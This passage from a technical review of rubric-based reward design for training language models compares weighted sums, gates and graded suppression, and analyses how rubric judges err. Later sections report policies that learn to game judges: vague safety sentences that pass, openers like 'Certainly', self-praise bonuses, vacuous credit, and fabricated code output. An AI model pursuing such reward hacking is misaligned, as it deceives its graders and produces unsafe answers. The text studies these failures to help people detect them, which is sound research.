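| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The product is highest at a quality of 0.36, and that quality becomes the reward. A reply that recommends fluids but doesn't ask the age gets −0.36. If both criteria were worth one point, the two replies would have the same points total.

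A criterion's difficulty also affects the reward. If both criteria have a discrimination of 1 but their difficulties are 2 and 0, a reply that meets only the harder one gets 0.62 and a reply that meets only the easier one gets 0.43. Mistakenly passing a reply on a hard criterion therefore raises the policy's reward more than the same mistake on an easy one.

Developers can't estimate these numbers from eight responses alone, so they use a small network to predict them from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and correct it with new verdicts during training. The network's predicted difficulties correlated moderately with the observed ones, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48.

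With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the trained model met an average of 75.1% of criteria across four test sets, compared with 73.4% for ordinary GRPO and 74.3% for POW3R. Each method was trained only once, so chance may account for part of the 1.7-point gain over GRPO. With two other base models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The typical response was shorter in every combination of model and dataset, which is a clearer benefit.

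Equal weights again predicted verdicts almost as well as estimated discriminations, the parameters closest to weights. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. A criterion that was met got a higher prediction than one that wasn't 79.5% of the time with estimated discriminations, and 79.4% with all of them set to 1. When they compared responses only on the same criterion, a plain average of the other verdicts did as well as the full model, at 65.8%.

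The theory also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. This assumption fits a physics solution better than a medical reply, which can be well explained and complete but still dangerous.

### A rare but vital criterion

A weight can reflect how much a requirement matters or how much we learn from its verdict about the current responses. These two aims conflict when a failure is rare but serious.

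Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the parent of a two-month-old with a fever. Seven say that the baby needs a doctor at once, which is worth 80 points. The eighth reply is unsafe because it doesn't say this, but it and three of the others recommend fluids, which is worth 20 points. The next table gives the advantages under four rules. The contrast rule multiplies the points by the variance of the verdicts, which is cruder than POW3R. The item response theory rule uses a discrimination of 1 for both criteria, and difficulties of −2 for the doctor and 0 for fluids.

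| Rule | Unsafe reply | Four safe replies without fluids | Three safe replies with fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | −2.45 | 0 | +0.82 |
| Importance × contrast | −1.70 | −0.46 | +1.19 |
| Item response theory | −1.09 | −0.69 | +1.28 |
| Equal weights | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

With equal weights, a reply loses as much for leaving out the fluids as for leaving out the emergency advice. The contrast rule penalizes the unsafe reply less than importance weights do because the other seven replies were safe.

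Item response theory gives rare failures more weight than its focus on information might suggest. If a response has a predicted 0.9 probability of passing a criterion, a failure moves the quality estimate nine times as strongly as a pass. But if failures on that criterion are typically dangerous omissions in otherwise excellent replies, they will count as weak evidence about overall quality, so the criterion will get a low discrimination and the penalty will shrink.

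The risk is greater when the developer uses the same theory to save judge calls. Before the judge has read the reply, a criterion with a 98% chance of passing offers 19% as much information as one with a 50% chance and the same discrimination. A system that judges only the most informative criteria would tend to skip the 98% criterion, so nobody would notice the unsafe reply.

Supporters of contrast can answer that importance alone is a poor guide to where training effort should go. *CoCA* (2026), a method for estimating how much credit each criterion deserves, gives special treatment to only two criteria per response. Choosing the two with the most points gave an average score of 63.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.4% for a random choice. Also considering how far the response's verdict differed from the group's average raised the score to 64.5%. Rubric points alone accounted for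 more than half of the total gain over random choice.

For a safety requirement, though, there is a strong case for keeping the importance weight, because it does no harm for a criterion to have no effect when every reply meets it. If each reply has a 98% chance of passing, all eight pass in 85% of groups, and the 80 points have no effect. In the other 15%, at least one reply fails, and the points should count in full. A developer who wants the criterion to affect training more often can keep its weight and add prompts on which the policy still fails. At a pass rate of 75%, all eight replies would pass in only 10% of groups.

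## How should mandatory and optional criteria be combined?

A response that leaves out the emergency advice loses many points if that criterion has a large importance weight, but under a weighted sum it can still make up those points on other criteria. Specialists in testing call this compensatory scoring. Under conjunctive scoring, a candidate gets credit only for meeting every requirement in a set. Many professional examinations combine the two.

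### How examinations combine requirements

According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, compensatory decisions, which depend on a student's total mark, tend to be more reliable than conjunctive ones, which require a pass in every exam paper. A total averages out the luck in several papers, while under a conjunctive rule a student can fail because of one unlucky paper. Teachers in healthcare still often insist that students pass every paper, whatever their total.

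The choice between a compensatory and a conjunctive rule matters most when the parts measure different things. The board examination for Japanese primary care doctors, which Onishi (2018) studied with generalizability theory, consists of a multiple-choice test, a portfolio and a clinical skills assessment with two scores, one of them for communication. A doctor who communicates badly can make up for it on the multiple-choice test under a compensatory rule, but not under a conjunctive one.

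Some licensing bodies require both a passing total score and competence on one or a few specific items. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) says this is meant to protect the public, for example from people who aren't ready to test drinking water. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a similar rule in a Nigerian course on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices. Trainees must correctly perform every critical step on a 62-item checklist and 80% of the other steps. Anyone who fails gets further training and another attempt.

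*Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an exam at Michigan State University's medical school in which students must pass four of six simulated cases. To pass a case, a student must reach separate minimums in communication, history-taking and physical examination. Strength in one skill therefore can't make up for weakness in another within a case, although a student can fail two cases and still meet the requirement.

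The strictness of a conjunctive requirement can matter more than whether there is one. In a surgical assessment with eight stations, *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* found that 9 of 13 trainees passed on their total score alone, and 9 still passed when they also had to pass at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so a fully conjunctive rule would have failed the other 12. Yet *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* points out that examiners usually fix the minimum number of stations in advance with little justification.

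To see how these rules affect a reward, suppose the parent of a two-month-old with a fever asks for advice. The rubric gives 6 points for an emergency referral and 1 point for each of nine minor criteria, such as recommending fluids. Response A meets all nine minor criteria but omits the emergency referral. Response B makes the referral and meets two minor criteria.

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
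|---|---|---|
| Compensatory: weighted sum | 9/15 = 0.60 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Conjunctive: all ten criteria required | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, as in the Nigerian course: the referral and 80% of the rest | Fail | Fail |
| Gate: the referral required, then the weighted sum | 0 | 0.53 |

Only the gate ranks the safer response higher. The weighted sum ranks response A higher, and A's score of 0.60 is the rubric's failure score retention. The two strictest rules give both responses the same score.

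A weighted sum could also rank every response with a referral above every response without one, but only if the referral weighed more than all nine minor criteria combined. The weights of the importance categories in *Rubrics as Rewards* differ by far less than this would require.

### What a weighted sum taught a medical model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested in September 2026 whether a policy learns to make this trade. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the measure most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training. One example is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

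Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed on a scale from 0 to 100. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

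The size of the measured damage depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged the main results, agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with each other (a macro-F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28. Still, two judges that compared the answers without a rubric also favored the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

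### The same criteria under other rules

The researchers then changed how they combined the criteria. In the simplest version, they sorted each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, without rewording them, and told the judge to pass a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Each group carried the combined weight of its criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of groups passed.

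Suppose one group contains the referral and two minor criteria and is worth 8 of the 15 points. Response A fails that group and passes the rest, so it scores 7/15 = 0.47. If the two minor criteria that response B meets are the ones in the referral's group, B scores 8/15 = 0.53 and now ranks first.

Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains by learning to meet one more criterion. Under the weighted sum, a minor criterion always adds 1/15 = 0.07. In the 8-point group, it adds 0.53 multiplied by the probability that the response meets the other two criteria. If the response meets each of those independently with probability 0.9, the gain is 0.53 × 0.81 = 0.43, but at probability 0.2 it is only 0.02. Grouping therefore gives almost no reward for isolated fragments, but it also gives a weak policy little reward for its first improvement.

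The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which states a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Results in this table are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
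| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 10.8, which still left its policy 17 points below the untrained model. Both methods also improved coverage. The group scores are added together, so writing more still raises the reward, and the ProRubric policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

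Partial credit within groups and a single overall mark both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the table doesn't show that a strict conjunction is necessary. The researchers conclude only that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results is harmful in this setting.

The tripled-weight experiment also does not rule out a heavily weighted sum. It tripled the weights of the critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria, and gave no points for formatting and duplicate items. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria then held about 38% of the available points, so a response could miss all of them and still keep most of its score.

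Missing criteria seem to matter about as much as the combination rule. When the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 43.1. They don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but a developer could include it.

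A penalty for moving away from the original model also helped when combined with ProRubric. At a moderate strength, the penalty gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5 with ProRubric, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 with the weighted sum. Halving the response length limit by itself made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

Rubrics can also be used to select training examples instead of serving as a reward. Fine-tuning the model on the answer with the highest rubric score from each set of six gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. This approach needs good answers to copy, and it lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score on a science test by 12 points.

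The results varied by subject. On a separate set of appropriateness criteria, the weighted sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. ProRubric also scored lower than the weighted sum on a test of research questions, where breadth is part of a good answer.

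### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Advice about what to bring to the hospital is worth little in a reply that never tells the parent to go there. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with a method called GEAR. Before training, a language model identifies these dependencies in each rubric and sorts them into three types. If the condition fails, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its value under a weak prerequisite, 20% under a strong one, and nothing under an activation condition. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the patient is pregnant.

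The judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1. If a criterion depends on one other, GEAR adjusts its score to

q = p × (c + (1 − c) × λ)

where c is the adjusted score of the condition and λ is the share kept when the condition fails. With several conditions, GEAR multiplies the factors in brackets. Suppose the judge gives the hospital advice 0.9 and the referral 0.5, and the referral is a strong prerequisite. The hospital advice then counts as 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

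A hard gate needs a rule for whether a score of 0.5 passes. With a cut-off of 0.5, lowering the referral's score from 0.51 to 0.49 would reduce the value of the hospital advice from 0.9 to zero. In GEAR, the same change reduces that value only from 0.55 to 0.53.

If five of response A's nine minor criteria depend strongly on the referral, those five together earn 1 point under GEAR. Response A then scores 5/15 = 0.33, compared with 4/15 = 0.27 under a hard gate on the same five. Response B still scores 0.53 if the judge is certain about the referral.

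Lv and colleagues trained two models, three times per rule, and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal tests:

| How dependencies affect the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (flat weighted sum) | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Condition written into each dependent criterion, then a flat sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Graded suppression (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

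Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies, and graded suppression did better. The order was the same when other judges, including GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, regraded the answers. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the flat sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. Connecting the wrong criteria lowered the Qwen model's score to 65.6, so reducing credit at random didn't help.

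Even strong suppression did better than hard gates. With the share kept reduced to 13% for weak prerequisites and 0.2% for strong ones, the Qwen model still scored 68.0. This suggests that much of the harm from hard gates comes from turning an uncertain verdict on the condition into a yes or no.

GEAR relies on finding the right dependencies. Human annotators accepted 92% of a sample of 180, but nobody measured how many the language model had missed. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as when a rubric accepts either of two treatments.

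### Gates on the whole reward

A gate can also apply to the whole reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The response gets the weighted sum of its scores unless one of these conditions reduces it to zero:

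- It scores below 0.5 on at least one essential criterion.
- It scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.
- It breaks a format rule, for instance by repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages.

Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the rollout group before applying the gate, which can make the gate harsher. Suppose three responses score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 on an essential criterion, all above the threshold used for stretching. The scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, the middle response has two partial scores and gets zero despite scoring 0.95 on both, though it could have passed if the other responses had scored lower.

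With each of three datasets, the whole system raised the average score over 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on final answers alone. The researchers didn't test the gate separately, so it isn't clear how much it contributed.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did test its veto, which multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on a special set of criteria, so failing any of them makes the reward zero. The system adds these criteria during training, when a judge detects the policy exploiting a loophole. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the policy wrote a computer script, so the system added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

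The judge looks for such loopholes by comparing the policy's best response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed the veto or the reference answer. They switched off CARE's other component, which adds ordinary criteria, to isolate this one.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
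| New criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New criteria with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| New criteria with a veto, found without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto helped on all three tests, but without the reference answer the policy did worse on two of them than with an ordinary rubric. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when it had a reference answer and with 67% when it didn't. Li and colleagues warn that a veto also amplifies the harm from a wrongly specified criterion.

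### How errors accumulate in a gate

A gate can also do harm even when every criterion in it is sound. Suppose a judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. A response that meets five mandatory criteria passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so nearly a quarter of acceptable responses get zero. *Testing in Higher Education* calls this kind of error a false negative.

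Taking the majority of five verdicts on each criterion greatly reduces the problem, but requires 25 verdicts per response. At least three of the five verdicts are correct 99.88% of the time, so the response passes all five criteria with probability 0.9988⁵ = 0.994.

| Mandatory criteria | 95% judge, one verdict | 95% judge, majority of five | 80% judge, one verdict | 80% judge, majority of five |
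|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% | 64% | 89% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.4% | 33% | 74% |
| 10 | 60% | 98.8% | 11% | 55% |

Repeated verdicts don't help, however, with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Mandatory criteria make the reward noisier because each grading mistake has a larger effect. Suppose a response meets five equally weighted criteria, and the judge with 95% accuracy gives one verdict on each. Over repeated gradings, the weighted sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. If all five criteria are mandatory, the reward is always 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.42.

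The four responses in the opening table have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A gate that requires a response to recommend seeing a doctor changes these to 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0, which gives response 1 an advantage of +1.51. If the judge misses the recommendation in response 1, that response also gets zero, and its advantage falls to −0.58, the same as for the two unsafe responses. Under the weighted sum, the same mistake only reduced its advantage from +1.34 to zero.

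Grading errors accumulate across criteria a little more slowly than they would if they were independent. Yu and colleagues' judge graded 95.0% of criteria correctly and made no mistakes on 87.3% of responses. With about three criteria per response, independent errors would give roughly 85%. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, two judges agreed on 97.0% of the model-graded criteria in single-turn tasks and on 97.8% of decisions about whether an attempt had fully succeeded. Judges can disagree about one requirement and still agree that an attempt failed because it clearly fails another. These agreement rates don't measure accuracy, since both judges can be wrong.

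A developer also needs to know how often a gate wrongly passes a response and how often it wrongly fails one, because an overall accuracy of 95% doesn't give either rate. With a lenient judge like the one in Zhu's checklist study, a response that met five mandatory criteria would pass 99.5% of the time, but a gate on the referral would also let through about one unsafe reply in ten.

### When every response scores zero

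Like a pass mark, a gate can leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. If a policy meets each of five mandatory criteria 60% of the time, independently, a response meets all five with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. The chance that all eight responses in a group fail is then 52% with a perfect judge and 61% with the 95% judge. In those groups, a response that met four criteria gets no more credit than one that met none.

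Gating the reward on mandatory criteria can leave little partial credit. In Bank-World, failing a mandatory requirement reduces the reward to zero, and each model scored zero on between 71 and 121 of its 200 attempts in each setting. Of Claude Opus 5.5's single-turn attempts, 112 scored zero, 84 got full marks and 4 were in between. On one task, all 32 attempts by four models scored zero. Bank-World is a benchmark and wasn't used to train these models, but a GRPO group of eight of those attempts would have provided no training signal.

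The single-group version of ProRubric shows the same effect in training. In 63% to 66% of its rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward, yet the policy scored only 1.5 points lower on coverage than with ordinary ProRubric and no lower on appropriateness. The lost signal seems to have done less harm there than one would expect from the number of wasted groups.

Yu and colleagues choose their training prompts partly with this in mind, keeping a prompt only if at least one of eight trial responses gets no credit on an essential criterion. This removes prompts on which every response would pass the gate, but not those on which every response would fail.

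### Why did hard rules help in one study and hurt in another?

No experiment has compared ProRubric with GEAR directly, so any explanation of their different results is an inference. The most likely explanation is that they base each decision on a different number of verdicts. ProRubric's judge reads all the requirements in a group and returns one verdict. GEAR's hard gates combine separate verdicts on the condition and the dependent criterion, so an error in either can remove the credit.

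The third row of GEAR's results table supports this explanation. That version has the same dependencies as the hard gates, but the condition is written into the criterion's text and the judge gives a single verdict on both requirements, much as in ProRubric. It scored about six points higher than the hard gates with both models. Some judges also pass a response that meets only half of a compound criterion, so a single verdict may be less strict than the criterion's wording and act more like a graded rule than a hard one.

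GEAR's hard gates also removed far more credit than a 5% error rate would explain. When human annotators had judged the dependency satisfied, the hard gates kept 23% of the credit, while GEAR's own method kept 65%. If the judge recognises each condition 95% of the time, a criterion with one or two conditions should keep more than 90%. Either the small Qwen3-8B training judge missed many conditions, or failures passed along chains of dependencies. GEAR found almost as many dependencies as criteria in HealthBench (10.9 and 11.5 per rubric), so one wrong verdict could affect many others.

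The two studies also measured different things. GEAR's tests used each benchmark's own criteria, which measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. Hard gates might have improved performance on held-out physician criteria without Lv and colleagues detecting it. This difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because ProRubric improved coverage too.

CARE's veto probably worked because its criteria are narrow. A judge can easily tell a sports broadcast from computer code, so the veto rarely penalizes an honest attempt. It's much harder to decide whether a medical answer is complete enough to deserve any credit.

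### When each rule is defensible

A weighted sum suits criteria that can replace one another. If a reply already refers the baby to a doctor, for example, good advice about fluids may reasonably make up for not explaining how to read a thermometer. The sum also suits tasks where breadth is the goal, and the writing results suggest that it doesn't always lead to padding. But the developer should check the trained policy on criteria that weren't used in training, because in the medical study, scores on the kind of rubric used in training rose while appropriateness fell by half.

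Conjunctive groups make sense when several criteria describe one piece of work that is useless if incomplete, such as a dose, which needs both the right number and the right unit. Giving one verdict on the whole group avoids compounding the errors of separate verdicts, but it makes mistakes harder to trace to a particular requirement. The developer should still collect separate verdicts on a sample of responses to see which requirements the judge misses.

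Graded suppression fits better than a gate when one criterion loses only part of its value if another fails. GEAR's evidence for it is clearest when the training judge is weak. A developer could also combine graded suppression with repeated verdicts. If four out of five verdicts recognised a referral, the referral would count as 0.8 when the formula adjusts the criteria that depend on it. None of these studies tested that combination.

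A requirement can defensibly gate the whole reward if a response that fails it is unacceptable whatever else it contains, as with the emergency referral for a two-month-old. There should be few such requirements, and each should be easy to verify. A program should check the value where possible, as in Yu and colleagues' system, where a judge extracts an answer from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. Among responses designed to fool the judge, 21.2% received undeserved credit when the judge made the comparison itself, and 18.0% did when the program made it.

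The policy also can't learn from the gated reward unless some of its responses pass the gate. If almost none do, the developer can start with graded suppression and introduce the gate once some responses in most groups pass. The final evaluation can use the gate either way, because it doesn't need score differences within a rollout group. An average that includes partial credit could also hide how many replies still leave out the referral.

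## What happens to reliability once a model is trained against the judge?

Developers usually check a judge before training, on answers from a model that hasn't yet been trained against it. Training then changes the answers. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of reply, the model earns reward for writing it and writes it more often. A mistake that was too rare to matter much in the test sample can be common by the end of training, even though the judge hasn't changed.

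### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose a judge checks whether replies say that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once. It passes 95% of the replies that say so and 2% of those that don't touch on the subject. Some replies say only that fevers in young babies can be serious. They don't meet the criterion, but the judge passes 80% of them. In this invented example, training makes the vague sentence common and leaves the real advice as rare as before:

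| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the advice | 50% | 50% |
| Replies with only the vague sentence | 5% | 45% |
| Replies with neither | 45% | 5% |
| **Replies the judge passes** | 52% | 84% |
| **Correct verdicts** | 93% | 61% |

The reward on this criterion rises by more than 30 points but the replies are no safer, which researchers call reward hacking. Repeating the grading reduces random noise but makes this mistake more common. A vague reply that passes a single grading 80% of the time passes a majority vote of five gradings 94% of the time.

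*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic because they depend on the prompt or on what the response contains. A random error is equally likely for all responses that deserve the same reward, so a policy can't learn to trigger it. The judge's reward gain is the gap between its pass rates for responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't. Random errors reduce this gain by an amount that stays the same throughout training, but in the example above the gain falls from 0.85 to 0.23 during the run.

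### Experiments with planted errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. They conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the policy can trigger make learning stall or collapse.

Egashira's team produced both outcomes in arithmetic, where a program can check the answer. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model trained with "Certainly" learned to open with that word and then reason mostly correctly, while the one trained with "python" wrote code and made up its output.

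The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much harm it did. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct value, and training stalled. In another, it accepted them on one side only. Egashira and colleagues found that the second version did more harm, even though it made fewer mistakes at the start.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a rubric judge by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the judge's ordinary score separately. In six of eight runs, the policy began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps, while the ordinary score stalled or fell. After training on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with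 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

The policy took longer to exploit a feature when, early in training, that feature appeared mostly in poor answers. In two runs the policy never exploited the feature, and the researchers suspect it was too rare for the policy to come across. A bias can therefore stay harmless for hundreds of steps before the policy exploits it, and a test on a few hundred early answers may not reveal it.

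Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### How much of the new credit is wrong?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect with ordinary judges and no planted errors. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) in separate runs on medical prompts and again on science prompts. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers at regular intervals, but these grades were not used in training.

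Every 25 steps, the researchers compared the training judge's verdicts with those from 25 steps earlier. A criterion is newly credited if the judge passes it now and failed it before. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The next table applies this to one invented reply to the parent of the feverish baby.

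| Criterion (weight) | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel members who reject it at step 125 | Newly credited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs a doctor at once (4) | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Asks how old the baby is (3) | Not met | Not met | 3 of 3 | No |
| Lists warning signs (2) | Not met | Met | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Recommends fluids (1) | Met | Met | 3 of 3 | No |

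The new credit is worth 4 + 2 = 6 points, and the whole panel rejects 4 of them, so the rate is 4/6 = 67%. The credit for warning signs doesn't count as exploited because one panel member accepts it. The credit for fluids is also wrong, but it isn't counted as new because the policy already had it. The study's own figures combine 300 test prompts in each subject.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
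|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Training against the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward stayed high. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it was 0.316 at the end of training. Increasing the policy's size from 7 billion parameters to 14 or 32 billion did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge; the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

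The rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its level, because some new credit comes from chance. A judge may fail a reply once and wrongly pass a similar one later, and the criterion then counts as newly credited. If the policy had stopped learning, all the new credit would come from such errors or from random differences between its replies. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same, but that wouldn't explain why the panel's score fell.

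The panel's greater strictness alone is also unlikely to explain these results. *Rubric Dropout*, which compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant and so can't make the two curves drift apart. With yes-or-no verdicts, strictness is only roughly constant, but it would have to grow a great deal to produce these results.

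An ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The strong judge's macro-F1 was about 0.80 in both subjects, while the weak judge's was 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. A developer could easily accept a loss of four to six points in exchange for a much cheaper judge. The panel members scored between 0.79 and 0.81, no better than the strong judge, so some of the credits counted against the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes.

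### What the judges wrongly accepted

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why each occurred, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as all of it | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice on fluids and clothing, and the reply covers only fluids |
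| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | The reply says that age matters but never asks how old the baby is |
| A related point counts as the required one | 29.4% | The criterion requires trouble breathing as a warning sign, and the reply mentions a cough |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading itself rather than from one particular model. The classification may have hidden some differences between the judges, since one model family described and classified every case. The largest group of errors suggests that splitting compound criteria before training would be an easy precaution.

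Judges that credit implied content can even pass responses that contain none of what the criterion requires. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that a judge had passed during training, deleting everything the criterion required and leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Pass rates for the two edits therefore differed by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

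The 1,000 responses were selected using the judge's own verdicts, so some may never have met the criterion. That would raise the figures, but the credit would be just as undeserved.

Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit and show that a single instance can flip the sign of a response's advantage. In the opening example of four replies about the baby, response 3 earned a reward of 0.4 and had an advantage of −0.45. If the judge credits it with asking the baby's age because it mentions that age matters, its reward becomes 0.7 and its advantage +0.55. Training then reinforces mentioning that age matters instead of asking the baby's age. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with these two judges, the training reward rose while a panel of three stronger models gave the policy lower scores.

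### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that comes from the policy itself, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses per prompt, and calculate how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

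Suppose the two averages are −1.0 and −0.6, a gap of −0.4. If the policy learns to write the same kind of responses without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric in view, the first average might rise to −0.8 and the gap shrink to −0.2. If the policy switches to fooling the judge, it stops moving towards those responses, so the gap stops shrinking.

The untrained model's responses are a good target when it can see the criteria. On medical prompts, the panel scored them 0.75, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing the criteria.

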